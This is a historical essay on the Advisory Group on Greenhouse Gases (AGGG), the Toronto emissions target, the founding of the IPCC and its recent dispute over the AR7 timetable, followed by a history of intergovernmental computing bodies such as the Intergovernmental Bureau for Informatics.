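Agrawala makes two objections to the limits. A particular forest or coast may have a threshold, but he thought the scientific case for a single threshold for all natural and human systems was still questionable ten years later. He also argues that scientists were not qualified to decide which changes society should tolerate.

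Both objections are sound. A botanist can measure how fast a tree species spreads, but the measurement does not show whether saving a forest is worth the cost of burning much less coal. But the participants did not hide that they were making this judgement. They had called Bellagio a policy workshop and invited officials to it, and they wanted yardsticks for judging what governments did. Any such limit includes a judgement about acceptable harm, whoever sets it. Nobody at Bellagio, however, had authority from governments to make that judgement, and the AGGG could not supply that authority.

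### The Toronto target

The Canadian environment minister, Tom McMillan, had offered in May 1986 to host a conference on the changing atmosphere. By February 1987 its planners had decided to use the results of the coming workshops. Jäger wrote the main background paper, and the organisers brought the working group chairs to Toronto early to brief them on it. Goodman, Jäger and Oppenheimer sat on the small committee that drafted the final statement.

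The conference met from 27 to 30 June 1988, during a severe heat wave in the United States, and so many reporters came that the organisers had to add press rooms. According to the proceedings, the World Meteorological Organization's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1989), 103 of the 341 delegates were natural or social scientists, while 138 were politicians, ambassadors, officials or advisers on policy and law. Another 50 came from industry or specialised in energy, and 50 were environmental activists. These figures conflict with the American Institute of Physics's description of the meeting as dominated by scientists. The delegates came from 46 countries, but 204 were from North America.

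In their final statement, published in the United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), the delegates compared the possible consequences of atmospheric pollution to those of nuclear war. They asked governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, "as an initial global goal". Half the cut would come from energy efficiency and conservation, and half from changes in energy supply. They also called for a framework convention and a World Atmosphere Fund, partly paid for by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries.

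Participants disagree about where the 20 per cent came from. Some told Franz that environmental organisations had hijacked the conference and imposed the figure. Others credited the working group on energy, where José Goldemberg, an advocate of efficiency and renewable energy, and Wolf Häfele, who favoured nuclear power, calculated that efficiency and new sources of supply could each provide 10 per cent. A third explanation is that delegates compromised between the scientists' 60 per cent and the position of some countries, which wanted to do almost nothing.

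The energy group's sum matches the final statement exactly, which makes it the most likely direct source. A separate working group on decision-making asked for a cut of 10 to 20 per cent by the turn of the century, so cuts of about that size also had support elsewhere in the conference. Neither group derived its figure from the tree research. The delegates wrote that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would take a cut of more than 50 per cent. They took the idea of a target with a date from Bellagio and chose a number they thought countries might accept.

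In September Canada's ambassador to the United Nations sent the statement to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. The AGGG had no such channel of its own. Environmental organisations and some governments used the 20 per cent target as a benchmark for years, though by 2005 global emissions were more than a third above the 1988 level.

### Why governments wanted something else

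Agrawala blames the AGGG's failure on its design. The American Institute of Physics puts more weight on politics, and reports that conservatives in the US administration feared that independent scientists would encourage strong environmentalist statements. Oppenheimer has some evidence for this. William Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him a few years later that his group's activities had played a significant part in American support for the IPCC. The administration wanted, among other things, to keep the activists from controlling the policy agenda.

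The order of events limits what either explanation can account for. In June 1987 WMO's Executive Council requested an intergovernmental mechanism to assess climate change, an idea that had come from the United States. The Bellagio participants proposed their limits five months after that request, and the Toronto conference met a year after it. Governments therefore cannot have made the request in response to targets that nobody had yet proposed, and the value judgements that Agrawala criticises cannot be why the AGGG lost its place.

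But officials could already see where the scientists were heading. By the summer of 1986, the Villach participants had asked governments to consider a convention, the AGGG had recommended measures on energy and CFCs, and Goodman had proposed workshops on policy. Nitze may also have been thinking of the 17 months between the council's request and the IPCC's first meeting, when the United States continued to support the new panel and Oppenheimer's group was most active. Nitze's letter is a recollection, and Oppenheimer has an interest in his group having mattered, but the letter fits what others remember. Peter Usher of UNEP recalled that governments distrusted the AGGG because its membership was too narrow and preferred a forum that included their own scientists.

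Agrawala himself includes American dissatisfaction with the AGGG among the causes of the IPCC. Much of what he calls poor design also made the group independent, since no government had chosen its members or set its agenda. The sponsors could have answered Bolin's complaint by giving the group a budget and having it report to WMO's Congress, but that probably would not have satisfied the US Department of Energy, which complained that government officials should have prepared the Villach report. The lack of government control therefore seems to have mattered more than the lack of money.

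### The last two years

The AGGG continued its work after the Toronto conference. It adopted a work plan in 1988 and had three working groups. The Stockholm Environment Institute, the successor to Goodman's Beijer Institute, published the groups' results in four volumes in 1990. One of these was *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990). Its contributors met reviewers in Rotterdam that April, agreed on recommended targets and wrote the executive summary together. They warned that current estimates mostly extended simple trends, although the climate might behave unexpectedly. They wanted governments to adopt targets despite the uncertainties and revise them as knowledge improved.

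The institute now describes this volume as the key source of the target to limit warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The volume may well have helped spread the idea, but according to the American Institute of Physics, some participants at Bellagio already preferred a total limit of 2°C in 1987.

In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute presented the four volumes as supporting material for work that others were continuing, especially in the IPCC. The IPCC's first assessment came out the same year and overshadowed them. By then most climate scientists had joined the work of the IPCC, which Bolin chaired. The AGGG last met during the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1990, but nobody formally abolished it.

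## How governments created the IPCC, 1986 to 1990

The IPCC began as an alternative to an early climate treaty. After the 1985 Villach conference, UNEP director Mostafa Tolba wanted governments to start work on a climate convention. Most US agencies that dealt with climate did not support immediate negotiations and proposed that governments first assess the science together.

### Tolba and the ozone precedent

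In 1985, 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. An informal group of legal and technical experts had done preparatory work for it. It was a framework convention, which means it set aims and procedures but left binding limits on chemicals to later agreements. In 1987, governments used the framework to agree the Montreal Protocol, in which they promised to restrict particular ozone-damaging gases.

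Tolba hoped to do the same for climate. According to Agrawala, UNEP had already called for a climate convention in its long-range plan of 1985. After Villach, Tolba consulted WMO and ICSU about a convention and wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act. The United States was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases and the largest funder of the UN system. It had also carried out the most climate assessments, but they disagreed. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended caution, while the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the effects could be catastrophic.

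### The split in Washington

The National Climate Program Policy Board, an inter-agency committee, discussed Tolba's letter during 1986. Its members wanted different things, and the eventual compromise gave each of them something they liked.

| Part of the government | Position on a convention | Attraction of the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Opposed using the Villach report to justify one, because officials had not prepared the report | Government experts would take part in future assessments |
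| White House | Considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive | More study would buy time |
| Environmental Protection Agency and State Department | Supported one, but wanted governments involved in settling the disputed science first | Other governments would become involved, which made a convention more likely |

The Energy Department may also have resented the Villach organisers for competing with it for scientists. It was preparing its own climate assessment in the early 1980s and wanted many of the same people. Some took part in both projects, but others preferred the international one. Energy officials tried to promote their assessment at Villach in 1985, with limited success.

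The agencies agreed that the United States should recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The phrase meant that governments would be the new body's members, but it left almost everything else about the body open.

They also had to decide who would sponsor it. WMO was the obvious choice for the science, but it knew little about policy. UNEP had that expertise, but American officials were wary of Tolba, who had alienated several close US allies in Latin America during the ozone negotiations. Joint sponsorship would involve UNEP without giving Tolba the control he had in those negotiations. ICSU dropped out, partly because it was more interested in research than in policy and perhaps also because it was non-governmental.

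### From a resolution to a panel

Before the Tenth World Meteorological Congress met in May 1987, the United States told WMO's secretariat what it wanted. In resolution 9, the Congress asked WMO's Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later, the Council asked WMO's secretary-general to work with UNEP to set up an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the "magnitude, impact and potential timing of climate change". Agrawala dates this decision to early June, while *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, gives May. UNEP's governing body welcomed the plan soon afterwards and asked Tolba to work with WMO on it.

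American officials did most of the detailed planning over the following months, and few records of their discussions have come to light. One proposal came from Alan Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office. Döös, a Swedish meteorologist, had helped edit the SCOPE assessment and had directed the World Climate Programme. He modelled the new body on the panel of governments that had found ships and satellites for the global weather experiment of 1978–79. After several agencies had commented, the proposal called for adequate representation of every region and seats for countries that made major contributions to "various aspects" of climate change, which could mean contributing to the change itself or to work on it.

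The US government never formally sent this proposal to WMO, partly because its permanent representative there resisted the idea. WMO had been closely involved in the drafting, so it took the lead and discussed the plan with UNEP. On 25 March 1988 WMO's secretary-general, Godwin Obasi, sent a slightly modified version to member governments and asked whether they wanted to be represented on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

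Obasi hoped to include the major emitters, the countries with the most expertise and a fair spread of regions, while keeping the panel small enough to work well. These aims proved incompatible. At its first session the IPCC gave each working group a small core membership, but it soon dropped this arrangement so that more developing countries could take part.

The planners also disagreed about how much the panel should cover. Scientists can say more about the physics of warming than about its effects, and economists' estimates of the costs are less certain still, so a report limited to physical science might have carried more authority. N. Sundararaman, an American official on loan to WMO, argued for a wider assessment. He had begun his career on a similarly broad US government study, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program of 1971–75. He helped draft the Executive Council's resolution, which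 covered effects as well as science, and became the IPCC's secretary in May 1988. That summer, WMO and UNEP expanded the panel's provisional terms of reference to include possible responses to warming.

On 26 October, Malta proposed a resolution in the UN General Assembly under which the panel would also consider legal instruments and elements of a future convention. Sundararaman therefore raised the possibility of five working groups in his papers for the first session. When the session opened in Geneva on 9 November 1988, Tolba gave a speech called "Warming: Warning" and suggested three groups, on science, impacts and responses. Most delegations agreed, and the responses group later took on the legal questions too.

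The delegates elected Bert Bolin as chairman. Governments had already negotiated who would chair the working groups: John Houghton of Britain for science, Yuri Izrael of the Soviet Union for impacts, and Fred Bernthal of the US State Department for responses.

The General Assembly then adopted resolution 43/53, based on Malta's proposal, on 6 December 1988, the day before it adopted resolution 43/78 D on nuclear winter. (Agrawala misdates resolution 43/53 to January 1989.) Resolution 43/53 asked the heads of WMO and UNEP, working through the IPCC, for recommendations on what a climate convention might contain. The White House had supported an assessment partly to put off a treaty, but within a month of its first session the panel had the job of helping to prepare one.

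### The Toronto conference and the summer of 1988

WMO asked for the panel that became the IPCC before either the Bellagio or the Toronto meeting. The dates therefore do not fit Oppenheimer's 1989 account, in which the Bellagio report provided a basis for the Toronto conference's recommendations and the conference in turn gave impetus to the creation of the IPCC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | US agencies discuss Tolba's letter and agree on an intergovernmental mechanism |
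| May–June 1987 | WMO's Congress and Executive Council pass their resolutions |
| November 1987 | Bellagio workshop |
| 25 March 1988 | Obasi invites governments to join the panel |
| 27–30 June 1988 | Toronto conference, during the American heat wave |
| 9–11 November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |
| 6 December 1988 | General Assembly adopts resolution 43/53 |

The panel already had its name three months before the Toronto conference, but the conference and the heat wave may have affected how much attention the panel received. The American Institute of Physics reports that politicians at the highest level became interested after the conference, and in September the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, spoke about global warming to the Royal Society. Malta introduced its resolution the following month, so the publicity may also have encouraged governments to ask the panel about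 a treaty.

### How the panel writes and approves a report

Under rules that it adopted in 1993, the IPCC produces an assessment in six steps.

1. Government representatives meet in a plenary session and decide what the next assessment should cover.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The chairs of the working groups choose the authors, who are not paid for the work.
3. The authors draft their chapters.
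4. Outside experts review the drafts, and the authors respond to their comments.
5. Governments review the revised drafts, and the experts from the previous round can comment again.
6. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They also accept the much longer report behind it, but do not negotiate each of its sentences.

For the IPCC's second assessment, completed in 1995, the group on impacts had between 20 and 60 expert reviewers for each chapter. In all, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in that round.

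The first assessment was less orderly. In 1989 about 170 scientists worked on it in a dozen workshops. The science group conducted a review much like a journal's, but with many more reviewers. Western scientists were concerned about how the Soviet chair was running the impacts group, so the panel's leaders pressed the group to consult more widely. The leaders set no review requirements for the group on responses, whose members were mostly lawyers and negotiators. Governments still reviewed and approved the summaries of all three groups.

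Delegates often argue about emphasis. Small island states want strong warnings about rising seas, while oil producers prefer to stress the uncertainties and the gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries point out that rich countries produced most past emissions, and rich countries reply that most future emissions will come from developing countries. These points can all be true at once, so delegates cannot use the scientific evidence to decide which ones belong in a short summary.

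Agrawala compares the approval sessions to "a fox-trot performed by a drunken couple". According to a British diplomat, the meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, that completed the first assessment in August 1990 opened with children's choirs singing about the future and finished a day late, at four in the morning, with most of the delegates on the podium shouting at each other.

The American Institute of Physics thinks the requirement for consensus was intended to paralyse the panel. It reports that lobbyists linked to American fossil fuel companies advised delegates from countries such as Saudi Arabia and Nigeria when governments first negotiated the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, by comparison, countries could decide by a two-thirds majority. But most IPCC delegates were scientists, and their colleagues expected a credible reason for any objection. At Sundsvall, governments avoided deadlock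 by accepting the working groups' summaries as they stood.

Lobbying cannot fully explain the rules, although the lobbyists may well have wanted paralysis. The IPCC did not formally require line-by-line approval of every summary until June 1993, after the treaty negotiations had led governments and industry to pay closer attention to its reports. Agrawala sees the requirement as a way to win governments' trust. It also made the wording cautious, often limiting it to what everyone could accept.

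Requiring government approval can also expose a weakness in the experts' work. In 1995 economists writing for one working group put the value of a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Their writing team may not have dealt properly with critical reviews, and in July the working group's plenary refused to approve the report.

### Competing explanations

Agrawala argues that Tolba's campaign, American dissatisfaction with the AGGG and the disagreement among US agencies led to the IPCC. The agencies chose the one proposal that all of them could accept. His account fits the dates and explains the vague word "mechanism". He explains less fully why other governments agreed, though he mentions American influence in WMO and UNEP and the importance of energy and land use to every economy. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, thought the small, informal ozone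 assessments could not be repeated because climate change was "born in politics".

The American Institute of Physics favours another explanation, that governments wanted control. *Origin and Design* cites an argument by the political scientists Peter Haas and David McCabe that the United States wanted more control over any decision to limit emissions. No other political body existed for negotiating such a decision in 1988. The United States chaired the working group on responses and reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic measures were effective and that further action was not urgent.

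This explains the intergovernmental form well, but no government controlled the whole panel. A British scientist led the science group, and Bolin, who had worked on carbon dioxide for thirty years, chaired the panel. Agrawala suggests that the many agencies and countries involved had such different aims that they had to accept an independent scientist as chairman.

Haas is better known for his work on "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and can persuade governments to adopt it. Bolin, Döös and their colleagues fit this description. They had worked together on earlier programmes and assessments, and some also advised governments. Their network explains how concern about climate reached officials and why the IPCC could recruit good scientists so quickly. It does not explain why governments insisted on being members, since the AGGG already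 gave the experts a committee of their own.

Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, another political scientist, emphasises the interests of bureaucracies. Environmental agencies tend to like proposals for regulation because these give them more work and influence. UNEP wanted another treaty after its success with ozone, and the US Energy Department was defending its own assessment. But agencies nearly always want more influence, so that desire cannot explain why they created a panel in 1987. Bureaucratic interest also pushed agencies in different directions, as the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about a treaty.

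The disagreement in Washington best explains when governments created the panel, and their wish for control best explains its form. The experts had more influence over its work than over its timing or form. Bolin had his own reason for wanting governments involved. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that scientists needed another assessment, Bolin told him that many developing countries did not trust reports in which they had played no part, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

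Only 14 countries from outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, took part in the first session. The number rose to 48 by 1990 and 98 by 1995. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on travel so that 80 experts from developing countries could attend its meetings.

### Could governments have done something else?

Agrawala considers whether governments could have signed a climate convention immediately after Villach. He thinks the science was ready, because it was at least as strong as the science behind the ozone convention and probably much stronger than the evidence European countries had when they signed a treaty on acid rain in 1979. But influential governments backed those treaties before negotiations began, and none backed a climate treaty in 1985. Serious action on climate would also have affected whole economies, because they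 depended on fossil fuels. The experts at Villach came mostly from developed countries and could not speak for any government.

Another possibility was a stronger AGGG, with funding and a duty to report to governments. Agrawala doubts that any small group of experts would have been enough, and concludes that something like the IPCC was an "evolutionary necessity". He makes a good case that governments wanted more involvement in climate than they had needed for ozone, but "necessity" is too strong because nobody tried a well-funded AGGG.

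He also argues that governments could have set up the panel just after Villach in 1985 at the earliest, which would have brought its first session forward by at most three years. WMO had appointed expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, but he thinks the information was then too sketchy to interest policymakers. Even in 1979, in his view, there was enough evidence to arouse curiosity but not serious international concern.

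The warming estimates do not quite support him, since they barely changed between 1979 and 1985. Governments had much the same temperature range available in 1979 and could have asked for an assessment then, but few saw any need for one.

### The first report and the convention

In its 1990 report, the IPCC concluded that the world had been warming, but that natural causes might account for much of the change. Its scientists expected to need about another decade to attribute the warming confidently to greenhouse gases. If emissions kept growing without new limits, they expected about 3°C of further warming before the end of the twenty-first century. The science group also warned that the rate of warming would be "greater than that seen over the past 10,000 years". Agrawala considers this statement very influential in the treaty negotiations.

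WMO and UNEP soon lost control of those negotiations. In October 1989 they had formed a small task force on a convention, which Tolba hoped would work as quietly as the experts on ozone had. But Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC, where developing countries still had little influence, and believed that climate was a question of economic development as well as science. They wanted the General Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually supported them. In 1990 the Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate the convention, leaving the IPCC to assess the science.

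The panel's group on responses had already discussed what a convention might include, which gave the negotiators a starting point. *Origin and Design* suggests that the group may also have protected the other two groups by giving governments a separate place to argue about policy. Bolin addressed every session of the negotiating committee. In June 1992, more than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. They promised to work towards stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The US government refused to accept binding targets and deadlines.

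Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the negotiations, said the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala presents him as a witness without a scientist's stake in the panel, though Ripert was not a complete outsider because he had chaired its committee on developing countries. He knew both the panel and the negotiations well, so he was in a good position to judge.

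### The timetable dispute

Since 2024, member governments have used their influence to delay a decision on when the IPCC will publish its seventh assessment. They agreed the timetable with little difficulty in the two previous cycles, according to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, told Reuters that such decisions usually took "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026).

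The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the 2015 Paris climate agreement that governments hold every five years. The next one concludes at a UN summit in November 2028. Some governments want the reports before the summit, in time to influence decisions there. Others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear in 2029.

Delegates reduced seven proposals to four at a meeting in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the approval dates.

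| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the summit. But the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and only the science report would be ready by then under any of the options.

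Governments could not agree on a timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that this was their sixth consecutive failure and that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the strongest supporters of a later timetable. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to publish research in time for the reports' authors to use it, or to take time off from their jobs for unpaid work. Russia's economy ministry argued that tying the reports to UN negotiations threatened the panel's independence.

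Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, thinks some countries are stalling, and other critics point to the oil producers among them. The concern about participation is reasonable, but many of the countries it is meant to help want the reports earlier. *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the group of least developed countries complained about the delay. Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline and still protect developing countries' participation, for example by keeping the review periods from overlapping.

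In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. That would not necessarily settle this dispute over the timetable, which involves many more countries. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that, after an earlier meeting in Bangkok, Skea said the few formal decisions governments had made by consensus were mostly to postpone.

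The United States, which first proposed the panel, has now left it. It missed an IPCC meeting for the first time in early 2025, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* recorded. In January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. It had been the panel's largest funder, contributing an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Annual contributions from all sources are now about 3.5 million Swiss francs. Skea warned that the panel might not finish the assessment without raising contributions above 5.8 million francs, cutting its spending sharply, or doing some of both.

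At the Addis Ababa meeting, India and several other countries refused to discuss the budget before the timetable, so governments left without agreeing on either. They met again online in early December and approved a budget for 2027. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* that this budget will allow the planned work to continue. Governments postponed the timetable decision to their next session, in Singapore in March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

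## International computing organisations and what they worked on, 1951 to the 1990s

In 1951, the year WMO replaced the meteorologists' old organisation, governments also agreed to found an intergovernmental body for computing. They signed the convention for an International Computation Centre in Paris on 6 December, about seven months after Turing's first radio talk. The centre later became the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), which closed in 1988. From 1960, computer scientists had a separate organisation, the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members were national computing societies.

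People in these bodies worked on subjects ranging from rounding errors to the effect of computers on jobs. Machine learning was on the programme at the conference that led to IFIP. But there is little sign that any of the bodies took up the possibility that machines might escape human control.

### A few machines for the whole world

Around 1950, informed people believed the world might need only a handful of computers, according to Passman (2004), who ran a science division at the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) in the 1970s. Computers filled whole rooms and did calculations for scientists, so it seemed sensible for governments to share one, as European governments soon did with the particle accelerators at CERN, which UNESCO helped to found.

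Pohle (2016), in *Information for All*, traces the proposal to the French delegation at UNESCO's preparatory commission in May 1946. The IBI's own account, *The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* (1985), lists four resolutions of the UN's Economic and Social Council, dated from October 1946 to August 1951, as the bureau's legal origin.

A committee under Harlow Shapley of Harvard favoured Amsterdam for the international computation centre, but in November 1949 UNESCO invited bids, and Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Denmark applied. Bruderer explains in *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe* that all of them hoped for money for their own computing institutes. Denmark soon withdrew to work with Sweden, and Switzerland gave up in the autumn of 1951. Herman Goldstine, a colleague of the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton, then recommended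 Rome, although he doubted whether the staff of the institute there knew enough about modern electronic computers. He also proposed a service centre instead of a research laboratory.

UNESCO coordinated research in other sciences through its own secretariat. For computing it chose a separate centre, which governments had to join and pay for on top of their UNESCO contributions. The United States and Britain were building up their own research centres and saw no advantage in another one. Poorer countries either did not yet know what computers could do for them or could not afford the fees. UNESCO took ten years to find enough members, which is why historians give different dates for the centre's opening.

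| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 December 1951 | Governments sign the convention |
| September 1957 | UNESCO starts a provisional centre in Rome with the Italian Institute of Higher Mathematics |
| 1961 | The centre begins work as an independent organisation |
| January 1962 | It opens, according to Bruderer |
| 1964 | It becomes operational, according to Pohle |

The institute in Rome had expected generous support from the international project. When the money did not come, Italy's national research council bought a large English computer, a Ferranti Mark 1*, which the institute inaugurated in December 1955 and used until 1967. Rome had already had a large computer for six years when the international centre opened there.

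### From a shared computer to informatics

If ten countries share a computer equally, each saves nine-tenths of the price, but its scientists have to send their problems abroad and wait their turn. As computers became cheaper, sharing saved less money and was just as inconvenient, and more countries could buy their own. France and Spain left the centre, disappointed by how little it had achieved, and by 1969 it had so little left to do that it nearly closed.

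The centre's Argentine director, Fermín Bernasconi, looked for a new purpose. Pohle describes a long process of reflection, which ended with the choice of the word "informatics" for the new name. The French scientist Philippe Dreyfus had coined the French original in 1962 by combining "information" and "automatic". The word covered how people used computers and what computers did to society, as well as the machines themselves. France and Spain rejoined in 1973, and in December 1974 an assembly in Paris formally turned the centre into the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. (The Union of International Associations, a research body that keeps a directory of such organisations, attributes this decision to the UN General Assembly in UIA's *Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)*. That is probably a mistake, since the IBI had a general assembly of its own.)

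The IBI's new task was to help people live with informatics, benefit from it and "understand better its impact on society". That wording would not have excluded a study of machines that might exceed human intelligence.

The IBI also had much of the structure that a host needs. An assembly of member states set its policy and budget, and an executive council representing 30 per cent of the members supervised the spending. The secretariat in Rome could commission studies, and its staff organised conferences where governments discussed the results. The IBI described itself as the only intergovernmental organisation specialising in informatics.

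Its great weakness was its membership, which peaked at 43 countries in 1985, including Brazil, Nigeria, Cuba and Iraq. France, Italy and Spain were the only rich members and the largest contributors. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Japan did not belong, although scientists in all four had presented work on machine learning or pattern recognition at UNESCO's 1959 conference.

Most members wanted help with development. The IBI opened regional training centres in Madrid, Mexico City and Dakar, and sent experts to Chile and Iraq to help write national computing plans. It also set up a committee to fit Arabic letters into ASCII, the standard code computers used for text.

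Pohle thinks the IBI put too much faith in technology. It expected computers to drive economic, political and social progress, and hoped that poor countries could skip the industrial stage. Its concern about control was with governments' control over the spread of computing. Its doctrine, agreed with its members, was that governments must direct the process because efficient administration would depend on it. In 1985 it warned that countries which ignored informatics might lose the power to make their own decisions, whereas Wiener had warned that people might lose that power to machines.

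### The conference of 1978

The IBI and UNESCO held the first intergovernmental conference on national policies for informatics in Torremolinos, Spain, in September 1978. About 300 representatives from 78 countries attended. The conference was a chance to raise any risk from computers with governments.

The IBI and UNESCO spent much of the preparation for the conference quarrelling. The IBI believed that it alone was competent in informatics and that UNESCO should keep to education and scientific coordination. UNESCO resented this view from a much smaller partner and thought itself better prepared to cover the whole subject. Both claimed credit for the regional meetings and working groups held beforehand. WMO and ICSU had also found their negotiations tedious, but they divided the work and kept the arrangement going for decades.

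Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, UNESCO's director-general, told the delegates that access to informatics was "synonymous with freedom". He warned that if informatics stayed in the hands of a few, it could become "a redoubtable instrument of power" and leave other states independent only in name. He saw the danger as coming from other countries that owned the computers, and his remedy was to give more people access to the technology.

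### Data crossing borders

In the 1980s the IBI took up a more specific problem, transborder data flow, which it defined as the movement of machine-readable data across national borders for processing, storage and use. A bank might, for example, keep its customers' records on a computer in another country. The customers might then lose the protection of their own country's privacy laws, and their government might have trouble getting information about its own economy. The bank would also be in difficulty if the foreign company or government cut the connection.

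In June 1980 the IBI held a world conference on these questions in Rome. It set up international working groups the following year and surveyed governments, telephone administrations and multinational companies in 1982 and 1983. A second conference met in Rome in June 1984 to discuss general principles for future negotiations. Participants suggested a third conference, training for officials in developing countries and a committee to study policy.

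This is close to how WMO and UNEP dealt with carbon dioxide. The IBI collected evidence from many countries, asked experts to analyse it and brought the results to a meeting. It had also drawn attention to the danger that badly balanced growth in informatics could worsen international inequality and tension. In the Declaration of Mexico of 1981, a group of prominent people under President José López Portillo warned governments of this danger and called on them to act.

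Pohle's *Going Digital* (2012) traces how these debates moved from who had computers to national sovereignty and dependence on other countries, which raised questions about treaties, compatible laws and technical standards. Governments disagreed more as these questions became more political. The rich countries could discuss them without the IBI, in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which issued its own guidelines on privacy and transborder data in September 1980.

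### The end of the IBI

France left the IBI again in 1985, and Spain left by the end of 1986. Both had been paying a large part of the budget, and several developing countries had stopped paying their dues. In 1987 the remaining members decided to close the organisation. At its closure it had 108 employees and debts of about $20 million, which UNESCO refused to take over.

Passman, who had worked for the IBI's rival, writes that the IBI had "run out of momentum". The loss of its main contributors explains the closure better, but its purpose had also become harder to defend. By the mid-1980s many governments were buying microcomputers, and several UN agencies had programmes to help them.

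The IBI's members held an extraordinary assembly in Rome on 28 and 29 November 1988 to deal with the closure. The IPCC had held its first session in Geneva less than three weeks earlier.

### UNESCO's own programme

UNESCO had meanwhile decided to run an informatics programme itself, and set out its plan in the 28-page *Informatics for development framework for an intergovernmental informatics programme* (1985). The Intergovernmental Informatics Programme dates from 8 November 1985, just over three weeks after the Villach conference ended. UIA's *Intergovernmental Informatics Programme (IIP)* gives the programme's stated aim as strengthening international cooperation and national efforts in "informatics for development".

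On paper the new programme had a much wider base than the IBI. UNESCO paid for it from its regular budget, so governments did not have to join another organisation. Owolabi, who worked in UNESCO's informatics section, counts 159 member states in *The intergovernmental informatics programme* (1986). He argued that informatics was so much newer than other sciences that countries needed to cooperate on how it could contribute to development.

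But the United States, which had the largest computer industry, was missing. It had left UNESCO at the end of 1984 after disputes over, among other things, the organisation's part in debates on news and information. The loss of American money caused a crisis, and UNESCO recovered slowly. The United States did not return until 2003. By then UNESCO had merged the programme with its work on libraries and documentation, a change that Lor's *The IFLA-UNESCO partnership 1947-2012* dates to 2000.

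The programme mostly helped to set up computer networks for researchers in Africa, South-East Asia, the Pacific islands and the Baltic countries. It also helped to set up a Latin American laboratory for protection against computer viruses. The laboratory dealt with software that people had trouble controlling, because a virus copies itself from one computer to another without the owners' permission. But people write viruses to cause that trouble, and the remedy is technical.

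### The Paris conference of 1959

Computing professionals began to organise internationally through a UNESCO conference. In 1957 a committee of American computer specialists suggested an international meeting, and in May of that year a UNESCO advisory committee in Moscow endorsed the idea. The International Conference on Information Processing took place in Paris from 15 to 20 June 1959. The American computer pioneer Howard Aiken was its president, and its working languages were English, French and Russian.

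In January 1951 the Institut Blaise Pascal, a French research institute, organised a conference in Paris called "Calculating machines and human thought", with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. It brought together what *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* calls "an extraordinary collection of people". When governments met in Paris at the end of that year, they discussed where to put a computer.

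The programme for the 1959 conference is in UNESCO's *Handbook International Conference on Information Processing* (1959). It lists about 60 papers for the main sessions, and counting them by session heading gives a good idea of what interested computer scientists at the time.

| Session heading | Papers |
|---|---|
| Pattern recognition and machine learning | 17 |
| Logical design of computers | 16 |
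| Methods of digital computing | 12 |
| Computer techniques of the future | 7 |
| Common symbolic language for computers | 5 |
| Automatic translation of languages | 5 |

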